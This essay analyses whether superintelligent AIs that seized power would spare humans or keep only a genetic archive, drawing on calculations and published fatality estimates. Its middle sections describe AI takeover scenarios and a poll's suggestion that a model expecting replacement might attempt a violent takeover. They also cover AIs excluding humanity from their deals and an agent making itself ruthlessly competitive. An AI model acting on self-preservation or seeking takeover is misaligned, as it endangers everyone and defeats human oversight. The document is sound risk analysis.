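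The rivals could avoid this by agreeing to pause together. If only one of ten equal AIs cared about people, it would have to give up about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its share, less than a billionth, to compensate the other nine for a month's delay and absorb its own loss. That small sacrifice could secure a deal if the AIs can trust one another's promises. A commenter on Soares's post warned that they might instead divide everything among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. That seems likely if none of them cares enough about people to raise the subject.

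Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. In that case, the race would end early and the winner could pause without falling behind.

Some AIs may not want to expand quickly, perhaps because they dislike change. Greenblatt thinks this helps people only a little, since one AI that does want to expand is enough to start the expansion unless the others agree on limits or stop it by force.

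### Whether competition removes slight kindness

Competition might also change what the AIs care about. In a 2024 discussion of whether AIs would be slightly kind, one participant imagined AIs with many different values building successors. The AIs best at gaining resources and making successors like themselves would spread, and after many generations their values would dominate. A tiny concern for people gives an AI no advantage, so competition could gradually eliminate it. On this view, the concern would survive only if the early AIs had it and AIs learned to cooperate before many generations had passed.

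Greenblatt replied that competition ultimately favours any AI that puts long-run power first, whatever it wants the power for. An AI that cares slightly about people can recognise this, do whatever it must to stay competitive, and keep its other values to act on once it is safe.

The participant agreed that patience and competitive values can substitute for each other, but expected the earliest AIs to be about as short-sighted and inconsistent as people. Selection would then act on their values first. The sooner patient AIs appeared, the more of the original kindness would survive.

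Competition would take a very long time to eliminate a steady commitment this small. If an AI devoted a billionth of its resources to people in every generation and its rivals devoted nothing, about 700 million generations would pass before its resources fell to half of theirs. Acting on its concern for people at the wrong moment is much more dangerous. If industry doubled every month, a one-month pause could halve the AI's industry relative to its rivals'. An AI might also remove its own concern for people. Another commenter pointed out that an agent could deliberately adopt a ruthlessly competitive character to win, which would take only one decision.

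Greenblatt's reply therefore gives more reason to expect the AI's values to survive than to expect people to survive. He accepts that in an all-out race, building huge shelters before the oceans boiled might take more resources than an AI with a millionth or a billionth of kindness could spare, though he is fairly optimistic that the AIs would coordinate before then. If they didn't, humans could all be dead by the end of the race even if the winning AI still cared about them.

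### Impatience and neglect

An impatient AI faces a similar problem even without rivals. If it would give up no more than a billionth of its resources for people, it could accept a month's delay only if it discounted the future by no more than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per year. At that rate, a galaxy settled 58 million years from now is worth half as much as one settled today. Most recognisable forms of impatience involve far higher discount rates.

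An AI might hurry because it expected its makers to replace it. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, which a member of the Effective Altruism Forum ran in December 2025, raises this possibility. Companies often retire a model after about a year, so a model with its own goals might attempt a takeover even if it would probably fail. It might use or threaten violence because it had no time for slower methods. The pollster thinks an AI that escaped its makers' control could be more patient, and so would be less likely to take over violently.

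Impatience doesn't clearly favour storing genomes for later revival. An AI that valued everything five percent less for each year of waiting would value humans revived in a century less than one percent as much as humans alive now. It might store genomes because it liked having them, but it would have little reason to plan on reviving humans from them.

An AI that gives humans a tiny priority can also fail to save them because it never acts on that priority. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, but the risk is highest while the AI is busy taking control and building. If heat from industry is already making the planet unliveable, an AI that first considers people ten years later will be too late to save them, though it could still find their DNA.

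### Why this period favours an archive

Stored genomes require almost no resources during the years when the AI has the fewest to spare. They can't resist the AI or help a rival, and they don't slow construction once the AI has copied them. Conflict therefore makes it much harder to keep people alive but hardly affects an archive.

The earlier illustration treated every power of ten from 10⁻³⁰ to 1 as equally likely for the strength of the AI's caring. That gave a 30 percent chance that the AI would keep living people if doing so took one billionth of its resources. If sparing them also added a one-in-a-million risk of the AI's defeat, that chance would fall to 20 percent, and the chance that it would keep only an archive would rise by ten percentage points.

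An AI that cares about the species could accept this exchange and restore humans once it is safe and has ample resources. One that cares about the people already alive has to risk sparing them, and it has little reason to keep their genomes once they are dead. Conflict is therefore most likely to produce an archive if the AI cares about the species but not about particular people.

Brain scans would be much harder to collect in the middle of a conflict than copies of genome databases.

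Even an AI that cares only about the species might keep a small living group as insurance against failing to revive humans later. Suppose ten thousand guarded people posed a risk in proportion to their number, so that if eight billion people added a one-in-a-million chance of defeat, they would add about 1.3 × 10⁻¹². Moving them into a shelter might delay the AI by a day, which would lose it another 5 × 10⁻¹³. If the AI saw a one percent chance that revival would never work, it should keep the group when

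0.01 × V > 1.8 × 10⁻¹²

where V is the share of its resources that it would give up for humanity to exist in the long run. That is true if V is above 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the AI were certain that revival would work, it would need a far stronger reason to keep anyone.

*Quick polls on AGI doom* includes three outcomes of this kind. In one, an AI keeps about a thousand people in a space station forever. In another, it puts about a thousand in a bunker while its expansion overheats the Earth, and their descendants later repopulate the planet. In the third, it freezes humans and revives them once the Earth has recovered.

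One respondent doubted that anyone had a good reason to give the freezing scenario more than a negligible probability. The respondent also argued that no outcome between extinction and a takeover that makes people better off is stable, because people who are powerless, useless and in the way end up dead. The pollster replied that humans have spared many species that were minor obstacles to them. Neither had much evidence about an AI in a hurry. The argument about instability applies less to stored genomes, because they would hardly be in the way.

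### Expanding first and then making room for people

Greenblatt's proposal is meant to save living people without slowing the AI when it is weakest. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he suggests that the AI expand at full speed first, then pause, probably for less than a month, to move people into shelters. Sparing the Earth as well, by doing more of the early growth in space, would delay the AI by less than three years and probably less than one.

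A rough calculation supports the timing. At 100 tonnes per person, shelters for everyone would weigh 8 × 10¹⁴ kilograms. Making steel takes about 20 million joules per kilogram, and if the whole weight took as much energy as steel, the AI would need 1.6 × 10²² joules. To supply that in a month, it would need

1.6 × 10²² J / 2.6 × 10⁶ s ≈ 6 × 10¹⁵ W

or about 6,000 terawatts. An industry that began at 12 terawatts and doubled every year would reach this in nine years. Its heat would by then have warmed the planet by about 2.5 degrees, which would do serious harm but leave most people alive. Lighter shelters would allow an earlier or shorter pause. Pollution, mining and the loss of farmland could kill many people before the heat did, so the AI would have to watch for those too.

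The plan works well if one AI already holds power securely. It doesn't help if the AI needs people dead to win. It may also fail in a race, because the pause comes when industry is growing fastest and rivals could overtake an AI that pauses.

### Published estimates

Greenblatt gives the most detailed figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. They all assume that a takeover has happened. He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from kindness or trade, and a 20 percent chance that such a motive isn't enough. Together these give

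0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

which he rounds to about 70 percent. He also sees a 30 percent chance of a large motive, above one part in a thousand, which lowers the chance of failure from 20 to about 15 percent and barely changes the result.

He then estimates the deaths from three causes:

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people, or do something as bad | 8% | 4% |
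| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | Kills 25% of people on average | 5% |

The extinction risks add up to a little under 25 percent, the figure he uses. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the total is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of everyone alive.

In a later comment, he raised the chance that most people die because of rapid industrial expansion to perhaps 35 percent, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 percent. The second figure is up from 15 percent if it concerns expansion alone, but unchanged if it covers every cause. He attributed much of the revision to uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

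He had also become less confident about the motives. He had earlier thought AIs would more likely than not be slightly kind, but now gave a 35 percent chance that they would care enough for their own reasons, alongside his 75 percent for trade. If the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 percent, close to his original 85. But he accepts that they are connected, and his figure for trade leaves out some ways trade could fail, so the true chance should be lower.

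Other people disagree mostly about this first step. A reader of the post on Redwood's site followed the same reasoning but put the chance that the AI would care even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10 to 15 percent. The reader thought that if developers had made AIs care about people in a way that survived superintelligence, they would also have aligned the AIs well enough to prevent the takeover. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with 12 percent lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from 68 to about 10 percent. Arnold put the chance of survival through the AI's own niceness at no more than about 25 percent, and said his own estimate would be much lower.

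The overall estimates answer slightly different questions:

| Source | Assumes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, in a 2023 comment | Takeover | About 50% that billions die |
| Greenblatt, in a 2023 comment | Takeover | 50% that more than 99% of people die, including 33% that everyone does |
| The same comment, after a later edit | Takeover | 40% that more than half die, 20% that more than 99% do |
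| Greenblatt, in his 2025 post | Takeover | 25% extinction, 50% expected deaths |
| Levin, 2026 | Nothing | 29% extinction or a tiny captive population, 8% that between 1% and 99% die, 63% that fewer than 1% die |
| Levin, 2026 | Takeover | 89% expected deaths |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom*, 2025 | Human-level AI | Median of 15% for mass loss of life |

Soares has not given a matching figure. He told Christiano that he expected people to end up dead, apart from possibilities such as distant aliens buying copies of them. He said he hadn't really tried to quantify his confidence and wasn't sure it was above 90 percent.

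Levin's 89 percent looks much worse than Greenblatt's 50, but much of the gap may come from how often each expects a bloodless takeover. Levin doesn't show his calculation. His figure follows if takeovers happen only in his first two groups, which total 37 percent, and if half of humanity dies on average in the second:

(29 + 0.5 × 8) / 37 ≈ 0.89

If half of the remaining 63 percent were also takeovers, and almost nobody died in them, the expected share of people killed in a takeover would fall to about 48 percent.

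The poll is weak evidence because only 12 people answered the question about mass loss of life. Their median estimate for AI taking power without mass deaths was also 15 percent, and about 80 percent of the 21 people who answered a separate question didn't count such a takeover as doom. The pollster also put the chance of mass deaths at 15 percent, partly on the reasoning that sparing the Earth would take only about a month, which the pollster valued at one part in a trillion of the future. Ord's figures put the month's value at about 17 times that, which is still tiny.

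None of these estimates gives a separate probability for a genetic archive. Greenblatt's set a rough ceiling, because his 25 percent for extinction would include a world with stored genomes and no living people. An archive is most likely where the AI has a small motive to spare people but the motive isn't enough. By his original numbers, those cases make up 0.85 × 0.20, or 17 percent of takeovers, though people survive in some of them. On the reading of Levin's figures above, the ceiling would be 29 in 37, or 78 percent of takeovers, but that includes captive populations. Turning either ceiling into an estimate would require working out how often an AI that lets everyone die would keep their genomes.
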